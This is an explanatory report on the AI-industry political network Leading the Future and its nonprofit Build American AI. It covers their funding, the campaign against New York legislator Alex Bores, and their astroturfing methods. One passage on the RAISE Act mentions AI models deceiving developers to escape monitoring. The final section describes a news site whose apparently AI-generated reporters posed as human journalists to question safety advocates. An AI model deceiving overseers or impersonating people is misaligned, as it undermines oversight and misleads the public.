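# Leading the Future and Build American AI: the AI industry's campaign against state AI laws, 2025–2026

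## What is Leading the Future, who pays for it and what does it want?

Leading the Future (LTF) is a network of American political committees that supports candidates friendly to the artificial intelligence industry. It campaigns for a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. Technology investors launched it in August 2025 to influence the November 2026 congressional midterms. Nearly all the money its main committee has disclosed came from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and from Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna.

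Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, a state law that sets safety requirements for developers of the most advanced AI models. Its main opponent is Public First, a rival network that supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards and has significant backing from the AI company Anthropic. Leading the Future lost its largest general election bet, a Senate race in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

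### Super PACs, nonprofits and preemption

US law limits how much a donor may give directly to a candidate for Congress. A super PAC (political action committee) avoids this limit because it does not give money to candidates. It may raise and spend unlimited sums to support or oppose them, as long as it does not coordinate its spending with them. This spending is legally called an independent expenditure. A super PAC must report its donors and payments to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes the reports.

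A 501(c)(4) nonprofit may campaign on issues and, unlike a super PAC, generally does not have to disclose its donors. Critics call this kind of funding "dark money". A network with both a super PAC and a nonprofit can therefore keep the donors behind part of its campaign secret.

Federal preemption means that a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress could replace state AI laws with a national standard that AI companies would have to follow instead. It could also forbid states to regulate AI and set no standard of its own, which would free the companies from state rules without giving them federal ones to follow.

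### The committees and the people who run them

LTF's lead committee, also called Leading the Future, registered as a super PAC on August 15, 2025. It collects the large donations and passes money to two other super PACs that buy the election advertising, Think Big in Democratic races and American Mission in Republican ones. According to an FEC complaint from the watchdog group Campaign Legal Center (2026), by the end of April 2026 the lead committee had sent $10 million to each affiliate and had reported no independent expenditures of its own.

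Build American AI, the network's 501(c)(4) nonprofit, runs issue advertising and recruits supporters. A state committee, American Mission Florida, has supported Byron Donalds for governor. Building the Future, a late addition, backs candidates who favour data centres, and it began running ads only in mid-October 2026, according to *Leading the Future* by the campaign-finance tracker Citation Needed.

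Two political operatives, Democrat Josh Vlasto and Republican Zac Moffatt, lead the whole operation. According to *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), Vlasto worked for the Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer and for Andrew Cuomo when Cuomo was governor of New York, and Moffatt was digital director of Mitt Romney's presidential campaign and is chief executive of Targeted Victory, a conservative consulting firm.

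Vlasto was also a spokesman and strategist for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and LTF's founders hoped to repeat what Fairshake had done in 2024. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, summarised the method as building up a huge reserve of money, using it to punish candidates who want regulation the industry dislikes, and spending on allies and potential allies in both parties. Fairshake helped unseat Sherrod Brown, a senator from Ohio who was sceptical of cryptocurrency, and spent $10 million against Katie Porter's Senate bid in California. Much of the value of such a campaign lies in deterrence, because a legislator who has watched a colleague lose may drop a bill before anyone spends money against it.

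LTF copied the practice of spending to support candidates more closely than the practice of spending to oppose them. Citation Needed counted $37.6 million in independent expenditures across 50 races. Half of it supported Republicans and 28 per cent supported Democrats. The network spent $8.2 million opposing Democrats, essentially all of it against Bores, and nothing opposing Republicans.

### Pledges and receipts

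LTF's launch figure was $100 million, most of it presumably pledges. When Quiroz-Gutierrez reported the launch on August 26, 2025, the lead super PAC had received $25.1 million, according to Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which covers 2025.

The committee said that LTF and its affiliated super PACs and nonprofits had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and still held $70 million, NOTUS (2026) reported. The super PACs' official filings of January 30, 2026 showed much lower totals for 2025, with $50.8 million raised and $49.6 million in combined cash, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026).

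The two totals differ by about $74 million. Some of that may be nonprofit money, which outsiders cannot check, and some may be money promised but not yet paid. Andreessen Horowitz paid a second $25 million in February 2026, and LTF was expecting a second $25 million from the Brockmans. If the committee had already counted both, they would account for $50 million of the gap, though this is only an inference from the size of the sums.

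Donors' actual payments are easier to establish. The table shows contributions to the lead super PAC only, combining the 2025 filing with Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for January to March.

| Date | Donor | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 22, 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz | $25 million | 33.3% |
| August 22, 2025 | Perplexity, an AI search company | $100,000 | 0.1% |
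| September 12, 2025 | Greg and Anna Brockman, $12.5 million each | $25 million | 33.3% |
| February 11, 2026 | Andreessen Horowitz | $25 million | 33.3% |
| **Total** | | **$75.1 million** | |

The venture firm made its payments as a partnership, and the committee attributed half of each to Andreessen and half to Horowitz. Each man's total is therefore $25 million, and the Brockmans' combined total is also $25 million. The four people supplied $75 million of the $75.1 million, or 99.9 per cent.

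This attribution can lead to double counting when adding up the donors. Campaign Legal Center wrote that wealthy investors had put "over $125 million" into the network. The donations it listed add up to $125.1 million, but only because the list counts the same $50 million twice, first as $25 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz and again as $50 million from their firm. The match with LTF's claim of $125 million for 2025 seems to be a coincidence and should not count as confirmation.

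Smaller donors gave to the affiliates. Ron Conway, the founder of the investment firm SV Angel, gave $500,000 in October 2025. A company that appears to belong to Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data firm Palantir, gave American Mission $250,000. Citation Needed put the network's combined fundraising at $80.8 million, of which the four large donors still gave about 93 per cent.

Large donations to the lead committee then seem to have stopped. Its receipts were $75.5 million, including bank interest, at the end of March and $75.8 million on June 30, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). Interest had brought in $225,000 in the first quarter, so a similar amount in the second could account for most of the increase. The network had reported $34 million in cash by late October, according to an Intercept analysis of FEC records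 cited in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

These numbers do not fully cover Build American AI. The lead super PAC gave the nonprofit $500,000 in October 2025 and reported giving it nothing more through March 2026. Yet the two groups ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption in 2025. Some other source must have paid for most of it, and the law does not require the nonprofit to name that source.

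### The Delaware companies

Think Big and American Mission also disclose little about how they spend their money. In its complaint of May 5, 2026, Campaign Legal Center calculated that Think Big had paid 96.8 per cent of its spending to Lantern Production Consultants LLC, and that American Mission had paid 94.4 per cent to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC. Both companies were formed on October 30, 2025, list mail centres in Nevada as their addresses and have no website. Campaign Legal Center found no other federal committee that had paid Summit Ridge. The company's only other political client was American Mission Florida, which LTF also funds.

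American Mission nonetheless reported paying Summit Ridge for television and digital advertising, text messages, consulting, website services and banking fees. Campaign Legal Center says the companies are clearing houses that pass the money to the firms that do the work, so the public never learns who those firms are.

Federal law requires a super PAC to disclose whom it pays. Naming Lantern and Summit Ridge may be enough if they are independent businesses that sell these services, but if they are extensions of the super PACs, as the complaint alleges, the super PACs must name the firms that the two companies paid in turn. The evidence for the allegation is circumstantial: the shared founding date, the mail centres and the implausible range of services. No document has emerged that traces a payment through either company to a hidden vendor.

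The sums have grown since May. By late October, American Mission had paid Summit Ridge $17.4 million and Think Big had paid Lantern $21.3 million, according to Bot Mutiny's account of The Intercept's analysis, which put the total at more than $30 million. The Intercept sued OpenAI in 2024 over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT. LTF did not respond to The Intercept, but had earlier told Wired that its tactics were legal. The FEC lacked the quorum it needs to act on complaints, so no ruling is expected for now.

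### The case against a patchwork

In its launch press release, quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, LTF promised to fight any policy that would hold back innovation, slow the spread of AI's benefits or "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Vlasto and Moffatt said a "vast force" was trying to slow AI down and "erect a patchwork of regulation". The organisers of Build American AI made the same point central to its work when they announced it two months later. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported that AI leaders feared individual states would overregulate and wanted uniform federal guidelines instead.

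The reasoning goes roughly as follows. A developer releases one model to the whole country, so if many legislatures each write their own rules on testing, reporting or liability, it has to satisfy all of them at once, and the strictest state in effect decides for everyone else. Compliance takes money and time that Chinese developers don't have to spend, so every month an American company loses to it gives China a month's advantage. Collin McCune, the head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, warned that without the right policies the United States would risk "ceding the future of AI", and with it economic strength and national security.

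The patchwork argument and the China argument support different conclusions. A strict national law would end the patchwork just as well as a lenient one, so the patchwork argument is no reason to prefer weak rules. The China argument counts against any burdensome rule, whether a state or Congress writes it. Someone who accepts the first argument and doubts the second could reasonably want a national version of the toughest state law.

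LTF opposed state laws and called for federal rules instead, but its launch statements, as Quiroz-Gutierrez and Axios reported them, did not describe what those rules should require. This matters because a federal law could block state rules without giving developers any duties. The history of LTF's backers also gave grounds for suspicion. Earlier in 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which by itself would have given developers no duties. The House of Representatives passed the moratorium as part of a larger bill, but the Senate removed it after opposition from both parties.

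LTF denies that it opposes all regulation. It told reporters that it supports federal rules and opposes only policies that would stifle innovation, according to Fearn. In mid-2026, Build American AI endorsed SB 315, an Illinois AI safety bill that had already passed, and LTF endorsed the RAISE Act despite having spent millions against its sponsor, as Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported. OpenAI had just suggested that these two laws and California's SB 53 could serve as the model for a federal law, which its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, called "reverse federalism".

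That answers part of the objection, but it came late and may not represent all of LTF's funders. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz also backs, opposed both SB 315 and the RAISE Act. LTF's funders agree that there should be one national rulebook, but they do not seem to agree on what should be in it.

### OpenAI's part in the network

The Brockmans gave their $25 million as private individuals. A long-running dispute followed, inside and outside OpenAI, over whether the company backed the gift.

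Lehane was involved in founding LTF. Obsolete, a newsletter sharply critical of the industry, gathered the earlier reporting. The Wall Street Journal reported that Lehane, Brockman and McCune took part in the first conversations about the need to shape industry-friendly policy, and WIRED reported that Lehane "helped set up" LTF. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which advocates for AI regulation, said Lehane had also been central to creating Fairshake. Transformer reported that people in AI policy circles believe Lehane chose Vlasto to co-lead LTF. This is hearsay, although neither OpenAI nor LTF denied it when Transformer asked.

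Lehane says he gave advice at the start and has not been involved since. He told one reporter that OpenAI was not "so much into the tactics".

One OpenAI employee told Transformer that staff pressed Lehane at a tense meeting in May 2026 to clarify the company's relationship with the super PAC. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on June 1, OpenAI wrote that it had not donated to any super PAC, that it neither directed LTF's activities nor had visibility into them, and that the Brockmans' support was personal. It added that no outside political group spoke for the company, and that groups working on AI policy should not use tactics like astroturfing, which means presenting a paid campaign as spontaneous public feeling.

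A month earlier, on May 3, the head of Build American AI, Nathan Leamer, had given Transformer a different account. "OpenAI is just one of them," he texted, referring to the "four separate entities" that he said funded his project. When Transformer later asked how the leaders divided their work, he replied that "the corporate funders all have a say" but deal directly with Moffatt and Vlasto, who run LTF, which in turn funds his group.

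Both organisations contradicted him. LTF said that none of its super PACs or nonprofits had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made its decisions. An OpenAI spokesperson said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to or been involved with Build American AI.

The public record cannot fully settle whether OpenAI is a funder. The lead super PAC's filings through March 2026 list gifts from the Brockmans and none from OpenAI, which fits the denials. But Leamer was talking about the nonprofit, which doesn't disclose its donors. The most innocent reading is that he said "OpenAI" when he meant its president, as people say "a16z" when they mean Andreessen and Horowitz. Even so, Leamer runs the nonprofit and thought of OpenAI as a funder with a say, which is awkward for a company that insists it keeps its distance.

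The formal position may matter less to LTF's influence in Washington than what people there believe. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist quoted by Obsolete, wrote that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what LTF wants. Obsolete concluded that OpenAI's leaders use the super PAC to kill regulation while avoiding blame themselves. That conclusion goes further than the evidence. By June OpenAI was publicly backing SB 315, a stronger bill than the industry-friendly one it had previously supported in Illinois, and LTF moved in the same direction only afterwards. This sequence could mean that OpenAI influences the super PAC, but it fits poorly with the idea that both were working to block every rule.

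The June statement pleased some OpenAI staff. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said he was happy that the company had published it and that he disliked much of what he had heard about LTF. By mid-July, seven current employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC formed partly to counter LTF. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000 of that, so the total is weak evidence of broad opposition among staff.

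By then Brockman had already decided to stop. LTF had said that he and his wife would give $50 million in all, and had told The New York Times in February that the second half would arrive in the first quarter of 2026. It did not arrive then or in the second quarter. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) cites a Slack message, obtained by the Times, that Brockman sent to OpenAI staff ten days after the company's statement. In it he said that he had no plans to donate more and that he felt terrible that LTF had become "so much of a distraction". He made no public announcement, and the news came out only on September 30. The Brockmans' representative and LTF declined to comment to the Times.

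Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI. Brockman's message supports the claim about internal pressure, since he wrote about the effect on his colleagues. He had said in May that he did not agree with all of LTF's spending decisions, but in the passages the Times published he did not renounce its aims. A spokesperson for Public First, a rival of LTF, said in October that LTF's "biggest backers are walking away", but only one such departure is on record. Andreessen Horowitz had paid its second $25 million in February, which left the venture firm's founders as the source of two-thirds of the lead committee's money.

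## Why did the network target Alex Bores, and what happened?

Alex Bores has represented part of Manhattan's Upper East Side in the New York State Assembly since 2023. He has a master's degree in computer science and once worked for the data firm Palantir. He says he quit during Donald Trump's first term because of the company's work on immigration enforcement (Associated Press, in Newsday, 2026). He sponsored the RAISE Act in the Assembly.

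Bores signed the FEC's *Statement of Candidacy* (2025) on October 20, 2025, to run in New York's 12th congressional district. The incumbent, Jerry Nadler, a Democrat, was retiring after more than thirty years in the House. The district is so heavily Democratic that the party's primary, on June 23, 2026, would in practice choose his successor.

### The RAISE Act

The legislature passed the bill in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19 after legislators had agreed to weaken it. She signed the original text because the agreed changes had to go through the legislature separately, the National Law Review explained. She signed those changes on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

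The table compares the bill Bores got through the legislature, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), with the amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Both deal with "frontier models", which take more than 10^26 computing operations to train.

| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
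| Developers with the main duties | Those that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue the year before |
| Scale of harm | 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Dangerous models | No release if it creates an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | No such ban |
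| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start date | 90 days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 |

The loss of the release ban matters more than the smaller fines. Under the June bill, the attorney general could have sued a company for releasing a model that was too dangerous, even if the company had followed its own safety plan, and could have sought a court order as well as a fine. Under the amended law, the state does not decide how safe a model has to be, and developers largely choose their own safety measures. A large developer must publish a detailed plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on its risk assessments when it releases a model. The state can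 fine it for breaking the plan or making false statements about it.

Some of the amendments made the law stricter. Large developers must send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally every three months, unless they agree on another schedule. The incidents they must report include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that raises catastrophic risk. Large developers will also fund a new office in the Department of Financial Services that will oversee these requirements.

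Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. They brought the law close to California's SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the $500 million revenue threshold is identical to California's. LTF had opposed the original bill but accepted the modified version, according to Newsday. LTF continued to describe Bores's views as extreme.

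### The first target

LTF named Bores as its first target on November 17, 2025, while Hochul was still deciding what to do with his bill. In a CNBC report carried by Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot* (2025), the network's leaders accused him of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country's lead in AI. Bores had heard the day before that a super PAC would spend "millions" against him. Bores (2026) wrote in The Nation that the figure became at least $10 million three weeks later.

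Bores replied that people in the industry were "telling on themselves" if they feared regulation by someone who understood their business, as Common Dreams reported. He also argued that LTF wanted to make an example of him so that other state legislators and members of Congress would hesitate to regulate AI.

The choice of district supports his view. A safe Democratic seat in Manhattan was an odd place for a network with several large Trump donors to spend heavily, as Morten Bay, a researcher at the University of Southern California, told Newsday. Bores's main rival, Assemblyman Micah Lasher, had also backed the RAISE Act, so LTF could expect that defeating Bores would make little difference to how the district's next representative voted on AI. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress and used to work for Google, also thought that both AI networks were partly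 trying to send a signal to other politicians (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

Deterrence may not have been the only motive. In Congress, a legislator who has already written an AI law and understands the technology could draft the federal bill as well as vote on it. That gave LTF a reason to prefer Lasher even if he and Bores agreed on every clause of the RAISE Act.

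### Advertisements about Palantir

Before the advertisements appeared, Bores told Politico Magazine that LTF wouldn't attack him on AI "because they're in the wrong", and pointed to polls showing broad support for AI safety rules. He expected the group to choose a higher-profile issue, as similar tech-backed groups had done. The magazine published the interview in March 2026 in its article on the campaign, *NY-12*.

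His supporters say he was right. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that LTF's attack ads criticised him for having worked at Palantir and did not mention AI safety. Many Democratic voters in Manhattan oppose Trump's immigration policy, so having worked for a company that helps enforce it was an obvious weakness, even though Bores says he left because of that work.

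This description comes from a partisan source and may not fit every ad in the roughly $8 million campaign. The post also called the group attacking him "a PAC sponsored by Palantir", which overstates the known link. A company that appears to belong to Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale gave to American Mission, but Think Big bought the ads against Bores. The attack was still awkward for the network because Lonsdale was one of its backers.

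If the ads left out AI, Bores's defeat is poor evidence that voters rejected AI regulation, because they would have heard LTF's objections to it mainly through news coverage and debates.

LTF made a different argument to reporters. Its co-leader Josh Vlasto said that Anthropic, its investors and the "dark-money groups it funds" were spending millions to send Bores to Congress. Other candidates took up this argument. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, told Bores in a debate that he was in the middle of "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic".

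Bores used the attacks to appeal for support. A week before the vote, he wrote that LTF's spending was "in its way, a credential". The Forum post made a similar appeal, warning that his defeat would frighten other politicians away from AI regulation. By June 3 his campaign had raised $3.7 million, compared with $2.6 million for Lasher, $3.9 million for Schlossberg and $6.6 million for George Conway, a lawyer and prominent critic of Trump. These totals don't show how much Bores raised because of LTF.

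### Public First and the other outside money

Most of the money on Bores's side came from outside his campaign. Public First, the network that spent the most supporting him, explicitly set out to counter LTF. Its head, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, denied that it was a tool of Anthropic. He told Newsday that it had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations, which he did not name, before Anthropic gave $20 million. By his figures, Anthropic had supplied about two-fifths of the money, a large share for a company with a direct interest in how its competitors are regulated.

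Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million to the network. Sledge reported in October that Anthropic had given millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that it not spend the money on elections. If that condition covered what Anthropic gave before the primary, the company's money did not directly fund the campaign for Bores. It could still have helped indirectly by covering the network's other work, which would let the network spend more of its unrestricted funds on elections.

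Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, separately pledged about $3.5 million. He said he got involved because of "OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates" who wanted regulation. OpenAI denies directing LTF.

A super PAC supported by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York City, also spent $10 million to promote Lasher, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Reports that described the race as a fight between two AI companies often left this money out of their headline figures.

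The published totals for Bores differ mainly because they count different groups. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* used a Politico tally that counted Larsen's super PAC along with those linked to Anthropic, while NOTUS gave a figure for Public First alone.

| Spending counted | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| LTF against Bores, shortly before the primary | $7.6 million | Newsday |
| LTF against Bores, final | About $8.2 million | Citation Needed |
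| Public First for Bores | About $13 million | NOTUS |
| Anthropic-linked super PACs and Larsen's for Bores | About $18 million | City & State |
| All super PACs favouring AI safety, for Bores | $19 million | Rogelberg |
| Bloomberg-backed super PAC for Lasher | $10 million | NOTUS |

The NOTUS figure can be checked against Sledge's analysis of FEC records, which found that LTF and Public First together spent $21.3 million for and against Bores. Subtracting LTF's $8.2 million leaves $13.1 million for Public First. Adding Larsen's $3.5 million pledge brings the total to $16.6 million, $1.4 million less than City & State's figure. Larsen may have spent more than he pledged, or City & State may have counted another group.

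LTF spent less than the $10 million it had threatened, and Bores's allies spent more than twice as much as LTF. But when the Bloomberg-backed group is included, about $18 million went to promoting Bores and about $18 million to attacking him or promoting Lasher, for a total of more than $330 per vote cast.

### The result

Lasher won with 41,940 votes (38.9 per cent), 4,303 more than Bores, who received 37,637 (34.9 per cent). Schlossberg came third with 10.9 per cent, followed by the scientist Nina Schwalbe with 7.2 per cent and Conway with 6.1 per cent.

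In a race this close, $8 million of attack ads could plausibly have made the difference. NOTUS called the result one of LTF's first victories in a competitive election. But Lasher also had strong advantages unrelated to LTF. He had worked for Nadler, who endorsed him on February 9, 2026, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)* (2026). Hochul and Bloomberg endorsed him too, and he represented the Upper West Side, whose voters had helped Nadler defeat the Upper East Side's congresswoman, Carolyn Maloney, in 2022. Rogelberg wrote that Lasher was expected to win, although the polls were less clear. An Emerson College poll in mid-May put Lasher at 22 per cent and Bores at 20, well within the margin of error, with 32 per cent undecided.

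Maloney endorsed Bores, and the New York State AFL-CIO (2026), the state's union federation, called him the labour movement's clear choice. He did best in the younger parts of the district, while Lasher was unexpectedly strong on the Upper East Side, where Bores had his Assembly seat. Television attack ads could have produced that pattern, since older people watch more television, but so could endorsements of Lasher from Nadler and Bloomberg, whom older voters knew.

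Nathan Calvin of the pro-regulation group Encode argued that LTF had helped Bores. He told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*) that Bores was polling in single digits before LTF got involved and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat in Congress. Calvin also pointed out that LTF did not celebrate the result. When Axios asked Vlasto about Bores's loss, he said only that LTF would keep backing candidates who support a national framework.

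The polls partly support Calvin. LTF's attacks made Bores nationally known, and his support rose. But a Schoen Cooperman Research poll in early February, almost three months after LTF named him, still had him at 9 per cent and Lasher at 8, so the announcement alone had not made Bores a front-runner. By May both men had climbed to around 20 per cent or higher, Lasher without any AI super PAC attacking him. Some of Bores's rise was probably what any serious candidate gains as voters start paying attention, and some may have come from Public First's advertising. The polls came from different firms, some with small samples, and cannot separate these causes.

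A third possibility is that the spending cancelled out. The dollar totals fit that idea, but equal spending doesn't mean equal effect. An attack ad about Palantir and a positive ad about AI safety may reach different voters, and one may work better than the other. Even if the money cancelled out between Bores and Lasher, it may have hurt the other candidates. According to City & State, all the super PAC money went for or against those two. Schlossberg led that early February poll with 23 per cent and finished with less than half that, though his campaign was also disorganised.

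The evidence suggests that LTF raised Bores's profile and also lost him some votes, but it does not show which effect was larger. Estimating the effect of the ads would require comparing similar groups of voters who had and had not seen them, and this race offered no such comparison. Both AI networks campaigned in the district for months, while the Bloomberg-backed group promoted Lasher and local politicians endorsed one side or the other. The four-point gap was small enough that any of these influences could have decided the race.

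Lasher, the winner, also supports AI regulation. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres. Bores could not name a policy disagreement with him when a New Yorker writer asked for one. Before the vote, Carson had told Newsday that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that "We win either way". In his victory speech, Lasher told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them.

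## How did Build American AI seek public support, and was it astroturfing?

Astroturfing passes off a paid campaign as spontaneous public feeling. Three tests help to identify it: whether the campaign hides its sponsor, whether the speakers are who they seem to be, and whether the organisers exaggerate how spontaneous or committed the support is.

Build American AI's methods vary widely on these tests. It announced its advertising campaigns but did not say who paid for them. It oversold its list of supporters, and influencers promoted its message without naming it. The worst conduct came from outside vendors, which used a news site with invented reporters and ran anonymous accounts on X. The network admitted that vendors were responsible, and in one case said it had not known about their conduct.

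### The campaign for a national law

The $10 million campaign for federal preemption began on November 24, 2025. Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy*, a repost of a CNBC report, described plans for television, digital and social media ads, and for 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices in the first week. At the time, Republicans in Congress and the White House were trying to put preemption into a spending bill that Congress had to pass.

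Nathan Leamer, the head of Build American AI, said there was "broad public demand for congressional action and a uniform national approach". The planned calls to Congress could not be evidence of that demand, since the group still had to organise them. Lobbyists of every kind organise such calls, and the people who make them may well mean what they say. But a congressional office can't easily tell how many of them would have phoned without being asked.

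Later polling supports the first half of Leamer's statement. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), 68 per cent of Americans thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, 22 per cent thought it had done about the right amount and 8 per cent "too much". Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents chose "too little". The survey covered 1,320 adult citizens in June and July 2026, with a margin of error of 3.5 points.

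The second half is much less certain, because the question was about "the government" and did not distinguish Congress from the states. The answers therefore do not show whether people wanted a national law to replace state ones.

The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that campaigns against big technology companies, asked voters a more relevant question. It polled the districts of Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, two members of Congress who had drafted a preemption bill. The group's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* reported that majorities in both districts opposed weakening state laws on chatbot safety and catastrophic risk. The group was campaigning against the bill at the time, and results from two districts are weak evidence of national opinion.

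### Half a million supporters

In early 2026 Build American AI said it had signed up more than 500,000 "grassroots advocates" and wanted a million by the end of May. The advocates were calling congressional offices, signing petitions and sending letters, but not donating, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters*. The group said it had built the list through online petitions and "digital outreach".

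Much of that outreach was advertising. The AI policy publication Transformer examined Google and Meta data for its article *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. It found that the ads used to collect sign-ups had cost $500,000 to $600,000 by the start of March and had received 10 to 12 million views. For 500,000 names, that is $1.00 to $1.20 and 20 to 24 views each. These averages assume that every supporter signed up through the ads. If some signed up unprompted, the average cost for the rest was higher.

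A sign-up shows that a person liked an appeal enough to give their contact details, but not that they knew about federal preemption or supported it. In some ads, the group asked people to help American AI "beat China" and keep jobs at home, and one ad included the line "Congress must act now". A person who wanted strict federal regulation could have responded to that in good faith, yet the group's template for letters to legislators included the phrase "let's clear away unnecessary regulations". In other ads, the group stated plainly that it opposed separate state rules, so some supporters knew its position when they signed up.

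Transformer accepted that the list contained many real people. Brad Carson of Public First called it "vaporware", a word for software that a company advertises but never delivers. That is too dismissive if supporters were phoning Congress. The word "grassroots" is the problem, because it suggests that people organised themselves. The number of calls and letters would be better evidence of commitment than the number of names.

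The list was politically useful even if most people on it never did anything. Transformer compared it with Stand With Crypto, a nonprofit that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase created. Stand With Crypto graded candidates, set up local chapters and took supporters to the Capitol. Few of its members became effective organisers, but they let the industry talk about "crypto voters" instead of a few rich donors. Politicians who dismissed the movement also risked seeming to dismiss their constituents.

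### Paid influencers

Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers and politics, discovered Build American AI's influencer campaign when a marketing agency, SM4, invited her to join it. Her report appeared in WIRED in May 2026, and The Tech Oversight Project's *ICYMI* (2026) reprinted long extracts. Agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video that presented China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. Other creators confirmed they had received similar approaches.

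The sample script began "I just learned that China is trying really hard" to beat the United States in AI, and continued with a warning that China could get personal data from the speaker and their children. The influencers were real people, but those who followed the script would be presenting a paid message as something they had just learned on their own.

Lorenz also found two posts from early April by influencers who usually covered family life and motherhood, one of whom had 412,000 Instagram followers. Both influencers praised American AI and labelled their posts as advertisements, but neither named Build American AI. The Tech Oversight Project called such posts "undisclosed influencer ads", which is slightly unfair, because followers could see that somebody had paid, though not who.

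That omission probably mattered to the audience. According to a briefing document, the group wanted to move beyond left-leaning family and lifestyle influencers to left-leaning political commentators, business figures and men's lifestyle influencers. Their followers might have been more sceptical if they had known about the network's Trump donors.

A paid influencer video that praises American AI and mentions no candidate probably falls outside the disclosure rules of both the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Federal Election Commission (FEC). The FTC expects people paid to endorse a product to disclose the connection clearly, but its guidance is for commerce and may not cover political messages. The FEC requires certain political ads to state who paid for them, mainly those that urge a vote for or against a candidate or ask for contributions. It does not require influencers to tell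 their followers that a political group is paying them.

LTF's claim that its tactics were legal is therefore probably true of the influencer campaign. The network would find it harder to blame this campaign on a contractor acting alone, because the agency said it reported directly to Josh Vlasto, LTF's co-leader, according to Transformer's account of Lorenz's reporting.

### A news site with AI reporters

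In April 2026 a reporter called Michael Chen, from the online news site The Wire by Acutus, emailed Nathan Calvin of Encode. Chen asked loaded questions and offered only a written interview. Calvin sent the email to Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a nonprofit that investigates AI companies. Johnston concluded in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* (2026) that Chen was almost certainly software.

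The best evidence was in the website's code, which any visitor could read. The code included a form for giving an AI background information for its questions and articles, a button marked "Generate Story Draft" and several references to an "AI interviewer". The site's records showed that somebody typically worked through all the problems flagged in an article in 44 seconds and published it 10 seconds later. The site published 42 of its 94 articles even though its automated reviewer had marked them as needing revision. Johnston also ran the articles through an AI detector, which classified only three as human writing. Detectors make mistakes, but the code and the records are also evidence of AI writing.

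Joseph Fuller, a Harvard professor, trusted Acutus and wrote that he was pleased to share his thoughts with a publication by "independent journalists". Chen also contacted PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. According to PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*, he wanted a response to an article about "escalating anti-AI radicalism". In another article, Acutus named the clients of an AI critic's consulting firm and reported asking them whether they would keep working with him.

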